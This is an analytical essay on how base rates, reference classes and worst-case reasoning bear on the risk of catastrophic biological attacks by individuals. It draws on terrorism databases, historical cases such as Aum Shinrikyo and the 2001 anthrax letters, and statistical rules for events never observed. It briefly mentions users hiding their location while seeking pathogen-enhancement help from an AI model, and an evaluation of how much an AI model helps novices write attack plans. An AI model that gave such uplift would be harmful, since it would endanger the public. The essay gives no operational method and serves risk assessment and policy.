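# Base Rates and Worst-Case Scenarios in Judging the Risk of Catastrophic Biological Misuse by Individuals

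## The dispute and the terms it uses

Catastrophic biological misuse is the deliberate use of a disease-causing organism or a toxin to kill very large numbers of people. Several states have run biological weapons programmes, and a few groups and individuals have attempted attacks, but no individual is publicly known to have deliberately started a mass-casualty epidemic. Because an epidemic spreads by itself, one success could kill more people than any terrorist attack so far. Specialists in biosecurity, who work to prevent the misuse or accidental release of dangerous organisms, have argued for decades about how much weight to give the historical record, which contains almost no successful attacks, and how much to give scenarios in which an attack kills enormous numbers of people.

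An official may have to decide how tightly to restrict an AI model that can answer advanced questions in biology, or a service that makes DNA to order. The survey in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* covered both safeguards that stop users from tricking a model into giving forbidden answers and a legal duty on DNA suppliers to check their customers and orders. Nearly everyone such rules would slow down is a student, a doctor or a researcher with an ordinary reason to ask, but a very few may not be. Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, notes that the AI company Anthropic had recently disclosed five cases in which users hid their countries while asking its model Claude for help in enhancing pathogens or toxins. The concealment does not prove that any of these users wanted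 to kill anyone or could have done so, and the official will face the same ambiguity with every suspicious request.

One adviser tells the official that attacks of this kind almost never happen, and that the restrictions will burden thousands of harmless people for nothing. Another replies that a single attack could kill a hundred thousand people. Both statements can be true, so neither settles the argument.

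### Base rates, lone actors and worst cases

The adviser who points to the record is using a base rate, which is how often an event has happened in a defined set of comparable cases. If 2 of a city's 400 warehouses burn down in a typical year, the base rate is 0.5% a year. The set of cases chosen for comparison, here the city's warehouses, is called the reference class. Choosing one is fairly easy for warehouses but harder for biological attacks. An analyst might count all terrorist attacks, all attempts to use a biological agent, or all the years in which some individual had the skill to try, and each choice gives a different base rate.

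Whichever class the analyst picks, it contains very few successes. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) puts the base rate of successful sophisticated biological attacks in the modern era at effectively zero, and contrasts this with computer crime, where analysts can correct a bad estimate using new breach reports and catalogues of software flaws. With so few attacks to check it against, an estimate of biological risk can stay wrong for decades undetected.

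A lone actor is one person, or a group of at most about five, acting without direction from a state or organisation. The limit of five comes from *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), which uses the older phrase "lone wolf". The definition includes Ted Kaczynski, the American who posted bombs to his victims, but excludes Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons, because more than five of its members worked on the project. A low probability of an attack by lone actors therefore does not imply a low probability of biological attacks in general.

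Worst-case reasoning, the other adviser's method, lets the most harmful outcome thought possible settle the decision, with little or no weight on its probability. A careful planner can prepare for the worst without expecting it, and may do so because nobody can supply a trustworthy probability. The security writer Bruce Schneier, quoted in the blog post *Bruce Schneier cautions people to be wary of worst-case scenarios*, is therefore a little unfair to such planners when he says that people imagine the worst outcome and then act as if it were certain. Decision theorists have a formal rule for choosing without trustworthy probabilities, called maximin, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* grants the rule's appeal but warns of serious problems where removing the worst case is itself costly or risky.

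### Expected loss

Expected loss is a way of putting probability and severity into one number. The analyst multiplies the harm of each possible outcome by its probability and then adds up the results:

expected loss = (probability₁ × harm₁) + (probability₂ × harm₂) + …

Suppose an epidemic that kills 100,000 people has a 0.3% chance of happening each year. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave the same yearly chance for a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000. The expected loss is 0.003 × 100,000, or 300 lives a year. A hazard that kills exactly 300 people every year has the same expected loss. Over a thousand years, the epidemic risk would produce about three epidemics and 300,000 deaths, the same total as the steady hazard.

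The example assumes that every such epidemic kills exactly 100,000 people. Real death tolls would vary, and this can greatly change the expected loss. If the yearly chance stays at 0.3% but one epidemic in ten kills ten million while the rest still kill 100,000, the expected loss is (0.0027 × 100,000) + (0.0003 × 10,000,000) = 3,270 lives a year. More than nine-tenths of that loss comes from an outcome with a yearly chance of 3 in 10,000. Two analysts who agree on how often attacks succeed can still disagree tenfold about expected loss because they hold different views of the rarest outcomes.

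People do not treat the steady hazard and the epidemic risk as equal. Sandman's risk communication column *Worst Case Scenarios* (2004) gives the example of a technology with one chance in a million of killing ten million people. Its expected toll is ten deaths, but ordinary people reason that it will probably kill nobody and might kill ten million, and the number ten describes neither possibility. Likewise, there is no year in which the epidemic risk kills 300 people. Sandman argues that high magnitude and low probability pull attention in opposite directions, so most people focus on one and neglect the other. People who are already afraid or angry focus on the magnitude, while apathetic people focus on the odds.

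Both habits lead to errors. Sunstein (2003), in *Terrorism and Probability Neglect*, argued that under strong emotion people attend to how bad an outcome would be rather than how likely it is, and that this helps to explain excessive reactions to terrorism. A dispute among physicists shows the reverse error, in which a low probability distracts from the size of the possible harm. Around 2000, two groups assessed a speculative fear that a particle collider on Long Island might destroy the Earth. One group put the chance below 2 in 100 million over the machine's ten-year life and described that limit as safe and stringent. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied it by the world's population and got an expected loss of up to 120 deaths. The other group's most cautious limit allowed for as many as 60,000. Such tiny probabilities had sounded reassuring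 mainly because nobody had done this multiplication. Kent stressed that the limits were ceilings on the risk, not estimates of it, and the physicists also had theoretical reasons to think the true risk was far lower.

It is less clear whether people also hold a considered preference against large accidents, beyond these lapses of attention. Many government agencies assume that they do and give large accidents extra weight. Rheinberger (2010), in *Experimental Evidence Against the Paradigm of Mortality Risk Aversion*, found no such preference among lay people or hazard experts in choices involving 1 to 100 deaths. *Equity and Public Risk*, however, reports that most participants showed "catastrophe aversion", preferring the certain loss of one unidentified life to many small independent risks that add up to one expected death but could kill several people at once. Rheinberger's experiment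 covered at most 100 deaths, far fewer than an epidemic could cause, so it provides little evidence about how people would weigh one.

There are also good reasons to treat the two hazards differently. The 300 certain deaths are a count, and officials can see next year whether a safety measure has reduced it. The 0.3% probability is a judgement, and if the true figure is 0.003%, the expected loss is 3 lives, not 300. Decades without an attack would barely help anyone distinguish between the two probabilities. Expected loss also doesn't reflect that 100,000 deaths at once could overwhelm hospitals that cope with 300 spread over a year.

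### Yearly and ten-year probabilities

Some forecasters give the chance of an attack per year and others the chance over a decade. To convert, start from the chance that nothing happens. If the yearly probability is *p*, a quiet year has probability 1 − *p*, and ten quiet years in a row have probability (1 − *p*)¹⁰. The chance of at least one attack in ten years is whatever remains:

ten-year probability = 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰

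| Yearly probability | Ten-year probability |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 0.3% | 3.0% |
| 1% | 9.6% |
| 1.5% | 14.0% |
| 10% | 65.1% |

Multiplying the annual probability by ten is close enough for small risks but not for large ones. In the last row, it would turn 10% a year into certainty. A ten-year probability *P* converts back to an annual probability of *p* = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/10), so a 10% chance over a decade is about 1.05% a year. Expected losses add up directly, so 300 lives a year is 3,000 over ten years.

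The formula assumes that the yearly chance stays constant and that one year's outcome does not affect the next. Many people who worry about AI reject the first assumption. If the chance were 0.3% a year for five years and 1.5% a year for the next five, the analyst would multiply the ten yearly chances of no event and subtract the result from one, which gives a ten-year probability of 8.7%.

According to InternetUA's *Axios назвало найбільший страх розробників ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a report by the American news outlet Axios, 272 researchers put the chance that dangerous AI capabilities would lead to catastrophe by 2030 at 12%. Spread evenly from mid-2026 to the end of 2030, this comes to a little under 3% a year. That is about ten times the 0.3% in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, but the two figures are for different events. The 12% covers dangerous AI capabilities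 of every kind, and it counts economic damage above $100 billion as a catastrophe even if few people die.

### Estimating, imagining and deciding

Much of the dispute comes from running together three questions:

- How likely is an attack? Answering this is estimating, and it draws on past cases, on intelligence about real groups and on knowledge of how hard the work is.
- How bad could an attack be? This is imagining, in the disciplined sense of building scenarios and modelling how a disease might spread.
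- What should anyone do about it? This is deciding, and it requires facts that the other two do not supply, such as what a precaution costs, who bears the cost and how well it works.

Righetti deliberately separates estimating the risk from deciding what to do about it, and offers yearly probabilities and expected deaths as inputs to high-stakes decisions. One of the two groups of collider physicists eventually took a similar position. After Kent's criticism, they withdrew their reassuring descriptions and wrote that they were not trying to decide what level of risk was acceptable. Kent thought the revision was scientifically adequate but found the politics troubling, because he understood that the government had already authorised the experiments partly because of the original wording.

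People can misread both scenarios and historical records. Audiences easily take a vivid scenario about an epidemic in a city as a forecast, although it describes how severe the harm could be. A record without successful attacks is evidence about likelihood, but people cite it as though it settled what to do.

Once the questions are separate, a person can consistently use base rates to estimate how likely a catastrophe is and worst cases to decide what to do about it. Shipowners know that very few voyages end in sinking, but they carry lifeboat seats for everyone aboard because lifeboats are useful only in the worst case and have to be big enough for it. They would be inconsistent only if they treated the lifeboats as evidence that the ship will probably sink.

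The official with the DNA service can reason the same way. Suppose she concludes from the record that the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack is 0.1%. She requires suppliers to check their customers, because the delay is short and the possible harm is vast. She has the checks designed around the most dangerous order she can think of, since the average order is harmless. Neither decision changes her estimate of 0.1%. She can also plan for the worst case without accepting every measure that might prevent it. For example, she can refuse to limit the service to a few approved laboratories because the loss to medicine would be too great.

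According to InternetUA, people in the AI industry consider an AI-assisted biological attack improbable but realistic enough to call for stronger safeguards. *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) likewise urges layered defences before AI-enabled biological weapons become undeniably advanced. This argument about timing can succeed even if the present probability is low, but it needs some reason to think that the probability could rise faster than governments can build the defences.

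### How the argument arose

From the 1960s until the 1990s, terrorists seemed neither willing nor able to use biological weapons, according to remarks issued in the early 2000s by Pacific Forum, a foreign-policy institute in Hawaii. By then, specialists had been arguing about the threat for at least a decade.

American assessments of the time mostly started from what a given organism could do and how exposed the population was, and paid little attention to who might actually use it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Background on Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) cites as an early example the three-category list of potential weapons agents that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention drew up in 1999. The Center, a Washington research group, conceded that the approach was understandable and to some extent necessary, because intelligence about real adversaries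 was scarce and a government has to hedge against disasters it cannot rule out. But it argued that scenarios built this way become unrealistic and lead to poor policy. Several reports had made the same point in 1999, before the anthrax letters of 2001, and in 2006 the director of the US National Counterproliferation Center told Congress that the key questions concerned the intentions and capabilities of actual adversaries.

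More elaborate mathematics did not settle the dispute. *The U.S. Threat Assessment Process and Oversight for Biological Research at NBACC* (Okutani 2007) records that the Department of Homeland Security finished its first bioterrorism risk assessment in January 2006, using probabilistic methods to set priorities for biodefence. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation called the assessment a significant computational advance but said it still took little account of what was known about adversaries. The Center argued that it might therefore help to plan a response but could not show how much bioterrorism should worry the country compared with other terrorism or natural disease. A model can describe the effects of an attack in great detail even when its estimate of how likely anyone is to attempt one rests on almost no evidence.

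In January 2010 a commission on weapons of mass destruction, led by the former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent, asserted that a bioterrorist attack severe enough to change life in the world's democracies was highly likely within four years. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Biological Threats* (2010) replied that exercises predicting catastrophe often used unrealistic values for how diseases behave and routinely ignored the practical difficulties an attacker would face. No such attack came in those four years, which counts heavily against the commission's forecast but would barely count against a forecast of one in a hundred.

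AI has reopened the question by changing who might be capable of such an attack. In *AI Is Reviving Fears Around Bioterrorism. What's the Real Risk?*, Hiebert quotes Roger Brent, Greg McKelvey and Jason Matheny, who say that technology is breaking down the barriers that still stop some individuals and groups. Hiebert also cites an early OpenAI test in which GPT-4 gave users only a marginal advantage over ordinary internet searches. Lone actors have become central to the discussion. Righetti chose to study them partly because they are among the least able attackers today, which leaves the most room for AI to make a difference. InternetUA reports that in June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and of the AI divisions at Microsoft and Meta, signed an open letter warning of AI-enabled biological weapons.

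The old division persists in the debate about AI. Olvera, in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, interviewed biosecurity practitioners and found that they share AI researchers' worry, but that the researchers start from the ways AI could help someone build a weapon, while the practitioners start from whatever most limits an attacker. The practitioners added that most people who want to do harm have better tools than a virus, which is hard to time and impossible to aim, and that AI makes many of those tools easier to use as well. Mauroni, in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, objects to the choice of scenario, quoting Rebecca Hersman and Cassidy Nelson, who think that focusing on the "lone wolf virus terrorist" leaves states and organised terrorist groups dangerously under-examined. AI developers can test what a model enables a novice to do, which gives them far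 better evidence about capability than was available when the 1999 list was written, but these tests cannot show how many people would want to use that capability.

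## What the record of past attacks shows, and which record to count

The best evidence on how many people have wanted to carry out a biological attack, and how far they got, is the record of past plots, but for a long time nobody had compiled it well. Binder and Ackerman (2019) complained in *Pick Your POICN* that most scholarship on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) terrorism relied on theory or on a handful of famous cases. Both men had worked at START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland. According to START's *Violent Non-State Actor Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear (CBRN) Data Portal*, earlier lists were either very narrow or accepted events with little checking. START built its own database, POICN, and many of the base rates in the current debate come from it.

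### The POICN figures

START's *Profiles of Incidents Involving CBRN and Non-state Actors (POICN) Database* covers ideologically motivated attacks, failed attempts, plots and "proto-plots", which are plans too vague to show a real intention. The version most analysts cite has 517 events from 1990 to about 2016. The rule about motive has varied somewhat. The database excluded crimes and personal grudges when the defence website War on the Rocks previewed it, but Ackerman and Jacome (2018), in *WMD Terrorism*, attributed 11% of the incidents to individuals or small cells with idiosyncratic motives. They counted 107 events involving biological agents and 400 involving chemicals.

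*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) narrowed the count to plots with an apparent intent to release something. It excluded the proto-plots and cases in which someone held a weapon only to make threats.

| Type of weapon | Plots with intent to release | Agent used | 100 or more casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
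| Chemical | 387 | 214 (55%) | 11 |
| Biological | 89 | 23 (26%) | 0 |
| Radiological | 42 | 3 (7%) | 0 |

Four of the biological cases caused ten or more casualties, counting the injured and sick as well as the dead. Over 27 years, the biological row averages a little more than three plots and a little less than one use a year worldwide.

Later data are similar. *Global Chemical, Biological, Radiological, & Nuclear Data Suite & Portal* (Binder, 2025) extended the database to 2024, bringing it to 593 events. Of these, 284 were attacks or attempted attacks, 28 of them biological. Since 2011, every biological attack or attempt in the database has involved a toxin, which is a poison made by a living organism and cannot spread from person to person. The broader Global Terrorism Database has more than 200,000 events from 1970 to 2019. *Going Viral*, an article on what COVID-19 meant for bioterrorism,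 found only 38 biological cases among them, fewer than one in 5,000.

### How a start date changes the rate

In the autumn of 1984, members of the Rajneeshee cult contaminated food with salmonella at ten restaurants in The Dalles, Oregon. *List of bioterrorist incidents* reports that 751 people fell ill, more than 40 of them were hospitalized, and nobody died. The cult wanted to keep residents from voting in a local election.

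POICN starts six years too late to include the 1984 Oregon attack. Its window, 1990 to 2016, contains no biological attack with a hundred or more casualties in 27 years. Starting in 1984 instead gives one in 33 years, or 3% a year. The Global Terrorism Database's window, 1970 to 2019, gives 2% a year from the same attack. If the analyst counts deaths instead of casualties, the Oregon attack no longer qualifies and all three windows give zero. The 3% is the least trustworthy of these figures, because a window that opens on a known attack is bound to give a high rate. A sounder start date would be one chosen for reasons unrelated to the attacks, such as the year when reporting became reliable.

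Such choices can change the result of a safety test. Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, used the POICN figures to judge an unreleased AI model. They asked people with little scientific training to write attack plans, some with the model's help, and had specialists estimate each plan's chance of success. The more sceptical of two expert panels gave the biological plans written with the model an average 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties, which was below the researchers' historical threshold of 4%. The researchers had based that threshold on the four biological attacks in POICN with ten or more casualties, because none had reached a hundred.

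If the researchers had added the 1984 Oregon attack to the 89 plots and counted only attacks with at least a hundred casualties, their threshold would have been 1 in 90, or 1.1%, and the plans would have exceeded it. That one case would have reversed the finding on the measure closest to catastrophe, but it would not have overturned the whole assessment. The plans fell well short of the 26% threshold for releasing an agent at all, and the researchers found no material uplift in biology, meaning that the model did not add enough to what people could do without it.

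### Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters

Two cases dominate discussion of the record. The first is Aum Shinrikyo, a cult with tens of thousands of followers and hundreds of millions of dollars. Righetti cites an estimate that it spent about $60 million in today's money on weapons of mass destruction. Between 1990 and 1995 the cult experimented with several diseases and a toxin, and every attempt failed. Leitenberg (2018), in *A Review of the Question of Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Terrorism*, gives two main reasons: the cult never had a strain of anthrax that could cause disease, and it lacked competent staff. The head of the biological work had a master's degree in a neighbouring field and reported a rapid success to colleagues who lacked the training to judge it. The cult did make sarin, a chemical nerve agent, and in March 1995 its members released it on the Tokyo subway, killing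 about a dozen people and injuring more than a thousand.

The second case is the anthrax letters, which were posted to American journalists and two senators in the autumn of 2001. Five people died and 17 fell seriously ill. The FBI eventually concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, had acted alone. He died in 2008 without standing trial. Ackerman and Jacome note that he became a suspect only after five years. They think his expertise and access let him produce a sophisticated agent, but that his crude way of spreading it kept the toll down.

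Neither Aum nor the sender of the anthrax letters resembles an ordinary lone actor. People who doubt the threat cite Aum because it failed completely at biology despite being rich and having scientists on its staff, while people who fear it cite the letters because one man succeeded. Aum had far more people and money than any individual, and its failure suggests that these cannot make up for missing skill. Ivins fits the definition of a lone actor because he took orders from nobody, but he had spent his career learning to handle anthrax and his employer supplied the laboratory. Very few people have that combination, so his case is evidence about insiders and only weak evidence about someone who starts without training or a laboratory.

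Leitenberg calls the 2001 anthrax letters the one outstanding exception in 25 years and complains that few analysts include them when discussing terrorists. Leaving them out makes the record look more reassuring than it is, but an analyst who treats them as typical would wrongly conclude that anyone with a grudge and a biology degree could do the same.

### One history, four reference classes

Suppose an insurer wants to know the chance that a 60-year-old man who smokes and runs marathons will die this year. Men of 60, smokers and marathon runners die at different rates. The insurer could look at 60-year-old male smokers who run marathons, but might find only a dozen, too few to give a reliable rate. This is the reference class problem. Every case belongs to many classes with different rates, and the classes that match it more closely usually have fewer members. The problem is severe for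 biological attacks because the closest match, lone actors who deliberately started an epidemic, has no known members.

An analyst therefore has to borrow from neighbouring classes, and each of them answers a different question.

**Biological plots.** POICN records 89 plots, 23 uses and no attack with a hundred casualties. These figures show what usually happens when someone with a cause sets out to use a biological agent. They are a poor guide to what a person seeking an epidemic would achieve, because about half the biological events in Binder's update involved toxins, which don't spread from person to person.

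**Attacks by lone actors with any weapon.** Most of these attackers used guns, vehicles or bombs, and some killed many people. In 2016 Omar Mateen, whom Righetti counts as a lone wolf, shot dead 49 people in an Orlando nightclub, about ten times as many as the anthrax letters killed. This class of attacks is most useful for judging whether an isolated person can prepare an attack without being caught. Righetti cites one American dataset in which lone attackers went an average of 1,900 days from their first preparations to their arrest, compared with 370 days for terrorist groups. But in another study, 76% of lone attackers leaked something about their plans. None of this shows whether such people could carry out the biological work.

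**Mass killings by trained professionals.** In 2015 a co-pilot deliberately flew a Germanwings airliner into the Alps and killed everyone on board. Ivins also belongs in this class. Its members already had the skill and the access, so their rarity reflects how seldom skilled people want to kill strangers. That makes their rate useful to an analyst who expects technology to spread expert ability more widely. But the data are thin. Binder's database lists 541 individuals who sought or used CBRN weapons, and the education of 393 of them is unknown. Among the rest, medicine was the most common field.

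**Epidemics of human origin.** Nobody is known to have started an epidemic on purpose, but accidents may have caused some. Righetti lists the "Russian flu" of 1977 as a possible case, and scientists still dispute whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory. Over the 50 years since 1977, the rate is zero if neither counts, 2% a year if one does, and 4% a year if both do. Starting the count in 1977 inflates the rate, as starting in 1984 did for Oregon. This class of events helps show whether a germ that escapes human control can cause an epidemic, and how often that happens. A regulator of laboratory safety needs to know this, but it doesn't show how many people would start an epidemic deliberately.

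The choice of reference class can change an estimate greatly. Righetti used several classes to estimate how often people might attempt an epidemic attack. Counting known biological plotters gave a rate of about 0.01 attempts per million people per year among those with a science or engineering degree. Counting plots against American presidents, a stand-in for rare and extreme violence, gave about 0.1. Righetti thought epidemic terrorism was probably more than ten times rarer than presidential plots, but also suspected that the databases missed many attempts, and in the end treated epidemic terrorism and presidential plots as about equally frequent.

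The rate also depends on who counts as a potential attacker, because that sets the denominator. Righetti divided 32 presidential plots by 400 million person-years (one person-year is one person living for one year). Americans have lived roughly 19 billion person-years since the Second World War, and dividing by that figure instead gives less than 0.002 plots per million people per year. Researchers have to judge which population to use, because they cannot work it out from the list of plots.

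Analysts have to use judgment in choosing a reference class, based on which part of the attack is most in doubt. An official worried about disgruntled laboratory staff should look at cases involving professionals. One who wants to know whether police would notice a stranger's preparations should look at lone actors of every kind. Analysts go wrong when they use a rate from one class to answer a question about another. For example, the 38 biological cases among 200,000 terrorist events don't show that an insider would fail.

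### The base-rate argument

People who are reassured by the record usually have something like this argument in mind:

1. Few people have tried to carry out a biological attack.
2. Most of those who tried failed.
3. The successes were small.
4. The future will resemble the past.

They conclude that a catastrophic attack in any given year is very unlikely. We can use the record to test the first three premises, but not to establish the fourth, which depends on how much AI and other changes make the future differ from the past.

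#### Few have tried

This is plainly true on the public figures, but those are incomplete. START's researchers use only open sources, and Righetti points out that state and local police in the United States have no general duty to report ideological plots they stop. Ricin, a plant toxin, shows how large the gap might be. Righetti found about eight public incidents in the United States this century, or roughly one every three years. Some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year actually intended to use it, at least 30 times the public rate.

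Some countries also publish far more than others. More than a third of the individuals in Binder's database operated in the United States, which Binder attributes mainly to the openness of American courts. The Chinese government reported only 24 events from 1990 to 2024, 22 of them by a single group in 1998. This is unlikely to reflect the real pattern of plotting in China.

Governments may know of further cases that they keep secret, but past hints of such evidence have been unreliable. Around 2008, two American officials told Leitenberg privately that several terrorist groups were interested in biological weapons. They offered no details, and ten years later no such groups had appeared. Public reports can also be exaggerated. Leitenberg judged all the reported al-Qaeda work on biological weapons in Europe to be spurious or trivial, and noted that even professional journals had credited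 Aum with a toxin it could not have made.

Undetected attempts have a less obvious effect on the argument than one might expect. Suppose the true number of biological plots was 30 times the 89 in POICN, or 2,670. That would badly weaken the first premise, but it would strengthen the second, since nearly all the hidden plots must have come to nothing. Large attacks are much harder to miss than failed ones, so the number of large attacks per year would hardly change. (An epidemic might be an exception, since people could mistake it for a natural one. Experts have not settled the origin of the 1977 flu after almost half a century.)

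Hidden plots would matter a great deal for the risk from AI, however. A tool that makes the work easier could be far more dangerous if thousands of people have tried and failed for lack of skill than if hardly anyone has tried, because it would have more people to help. The record of successful attacks would be the same in both cases.

#### Do attackers prefer simple weapons?

One common explanation for the small number of attempts is that terrorists prefer weapons they know will work. Ackerman and Jacome describe most terrorists as conservative and imitative, and the data fit that description. In Binder's update, 77% of all CBRN events involved chemicals, which are generally easier to obtain and use than living organisms. At least 12 of the 32 plots that plotters are known to have abandoned led to a later plot with conventional weapons. One British couple planned to use ricin in 2016 and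 then switched to a bomb. Aum turned to sarin after its biological work failed.

Plotters can switch from conventional weapons to chemical ones as well as the reverse. In 2017 a cell in Sydney, directed by the Islamic State, dropped a plan for a chemical attack and tried to bomb an airliner. When that failed, the cell went back to chemicals, and police then stopped it. The plotters seem to have wanted any weapon they could get to work, rather than having a lasting preference for simple ones. Binder also suspects that some successful conventional attackers considered CBRN weapons first and gave up without anyone noticing, though nobody has demonstrated this.

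The evidence therefore supports only the claim that most attackers choose simple weapons when the alternatives are difficult. It does not show what they would choose if biological weapons became easier. It also provides little evidence about the unusual person who wants to kill as many people as possible, because guns and bombs cannot kill on the scale that person wants. *Going Viral* gives the example of RISE, a group in Chicago in the 1970s that hoped to kill off most of humanity and repopulate the Earth with enlightened environmentalists. Such people are so rare that they barely affect the statistics about weapon choice, but they are the ones an official most needs to worry about.

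#### Most of them failed

Whether this is true depends partly on what counts as failure. If success means using an agent, 66 of the 89 biological plots in POICN failed. If it means only acquiring one, the results vary with the source. Righetti found that 10 of the 48 individuals in START's database who sought biological agents acquired them, about one in five. In an older study of the twentieth century by the historian Seth Carus, terrorists acquired an agent in 8 of 14 cases. Righetti expects Carus's figure to be too high. Successes are easier to observe than failures, which may inflate the START figure as well. But Righetti also notes that ordinary biological equipment may be easier to get than some of the closely monitored substances in the database, and keeps the estimate at about 20%.

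The reasons for failure matter more than the exact rate. Al-Qaeda failed for much the same reasons as Aum. According to Leitenberg, it never had a strain of anthrax that could cause disease, and it gave the work to a man with a bachelor's degree and some experience of testing blood and urine. Such failures are evidence that the work is hard, whereas a plot stopped by police may show only that the police were effective. Binder found that the number of plots that never became attacks rose and fell roughly with enforcement. A low success rate that depends on policing could rise if policing weakened or plotters became better at hiding.

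The premise that most attempts fail is strongest for outsiders. Binder found that sophisticated biological work was extremely rare and limited to criminal cases involving insiders. There are too few insider cases to say that most fail, and the best-known one succeeded.

#### The successes were small

No biological attack in POICN caused as many as a hundred casualties. The Oregon attack, which is not in POICN, did, but it killed nobody. These low tolls are the most reassuring part of the record, but the attackers' aims partly explain them. The Rajneeshees, who carried out the Oregon attack, wanted to make people too ill to vote. *Going Viral* suggests that the anthrax letters were meant at least partly to frighten people and disrupt society. A low death toll from an attacker who was not trying to kill many people is weak evidence about what someone who was trying to could have done.

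Counting only ideological attacks also leaves out some deadly cases. In Binder's database of individuals, 12 people working alone carried out CBRN attacks that killed at least five people each, 203 in total. All 12 had criminal motives, and only one was known to have an advanced education. START now keeps a separate list of criminal events, most of them since 2014, and its 71 cases caused at least 64 deaths and 3,180 injuries. These cases show that an analyst who looks only at terrorists will underestimate how much harm one person can do with an unconventional weapon. Most of the attacks on START's list used chemicals, however, so the list is not evidence that biological attacks are deadlier than they seem.

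*Scale Invariance in Global Terrorism* (Clauset and Young, 2018) studied attacks of all kinds between 1968 and 2004 and found that their severity had a heavy tail, meaning that a few extreme events account for most of the total harm. The estimated exponent was close to two, so attacks at least ten times as severe are about a tenth as common. If biological attacks followed the same pattern and four had caused ten or more casualties, we would expect only 0.4 to have caused a hundred or more, and 0.04 a thousand or more. A record as short as POICN's would then probably contain no attack with a hundred or more casualties, even if much larger ones were possible.

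Four cases are too few to show whether biological attacks follow that pattern. An attack with a contagious disease might not, because most would probably infect few people or none, while one that spread could go on killing long after the attacker had stopped. The small successful attacks in POICN are good evidence about toxins and other agents that do not spread, but much weaker evidence about how many people an epidemic would kill.

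## Estimating the chance of an event that has never happened

In *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, Quigley, Revie and Dawson describe a hospital that moves its low-risk heart patients to ordinary wards, where none of the first 100 comes to harm. They show that the risk is evidently low, but that nobody can infer from 100 patients that it is zero. Anyone who judges the risk of catastrophic biological misuse from the record has the same problem with fewer observations. If we count from the anthrax letters of 2001, the record is about 25 years without a catastrophic attack.

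### What 25 quiet years rule out

If the yearly probability of a catastrophic attack is *p* and does not change, 25 quiet years in a row have probability (1 − *p*)²⁵. At 50% a year, such a run would be a fluke of about one in 33 million, so the record rules that figure out. To set an upper limit, statisticians usually look for the value of *p* at which the quiet run would have had only a 5% chance:

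(1 − *p*)²⁵ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/25) = 11.3%

This is the 95% upper bound. The rule of three approximates it by dividing 3 by the number of observations, which here gives 12%. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had performed more than 30 operations without a particular complication, so it is slightly rough for 25 years. An analyst who counts from 1945 has about 80 years without an attack and a bound of 3.7%, but must assume that an individual could have carried out such an attack in the 1950s.

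People easily mistake the upper bound for an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new dye for X-ray scans that had caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The old dye caused them in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% for the new dye, 12 times the old rate, although nothing suggested that the new dye was worse. The bound was high only because 167 patients were too few to give a lower one. Drug regulators still require the rule, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that it can make a side effect nobody has seen look more common than it is.

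Using the ceiling as an estimate is not always cautious, because overstating one number can understate another. For the epidemic that kills 100,000 people, it raises the expected loss from 300 lives a year to 12,000, but in other cases it makes a danger look smaller. Smith's newborn daughter was the first of about 13,000 babies to test positive in an experimental screening programme for rare disorders. The chance that she was really ill depended on how often the test raised false alarms, and it had not yet raised one. With the rule-of-three ceiling for false alarms, her chance of being ill came to 1.8%, about a third of the 5.3% given by the best estimate that Smith and Winkler could make after consulting medical experts. Winkler and his co-authors concluded that analysts should be candid about everything they know rather than try to choose conservative inputs.

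### Laplace's rule and the choice of a prior

A best estimate needs a prior, which is a judgement of how plausible each value of *p* was before anyone looked at the record. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace treated every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, derives the result: after *r* events in *m* trials, the chance of an event in the next trial is (*r* + 1)/(*m* + 2). With no attacks in 25 years, the estimate is the average of all possible values of *p*, each weighted by its chance of producing the quiet run:

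∫ *p*(1 − *p*)²⁵ d*p* ÷ ∫ (1 − *p*)²⁵ d*p* = (1/702) ÷ (1/26) = 1/27, or about 3.7%

In effect, the rule adds two imaginary years to the record, one with an attack and one without.

Laplace applied his rule to the sunrise. Counting 1,826,213 days of recorded history, he put the odds that the sun would rise again at 1,826,214 to one, and critics ridiculed him for it. The rule ignores what we know about why the sun rises, which is far better evidence than a count of mornings. It also gives strange results over long periods. In 1918 the philosopher C. D. Broad derived a formula for the chance that a whole series will be uniform, given that its first part was. By that formula, a century whose first 25 years were free of catastrophic attacks has a 26/101 chance of staying free of them to the end. The rule therefore implies a 74% chance of a catastrophic attack in the next 75 years.

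The answer also depends on the unit of time. If an analyst treats the past 25 years without an attack as one trial, Laplace's rule gives a one-in-three chance of an attack in the next 25. If each year is a trial, the chance is 49%. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) removes this inconsistency. After *T* years without an event, it puts the chance of none in the next *t* years at 1/(1 + *t*/*T*). The chance of an attack next year is then 1/26, or 3.8%, whether the analyst counts in years or days. Sevilla and Erdil warn that both versions overestimate the chance when there is good reason to expect a long wait and the record is still short, and catastrophic attacks fit that description fairly well.

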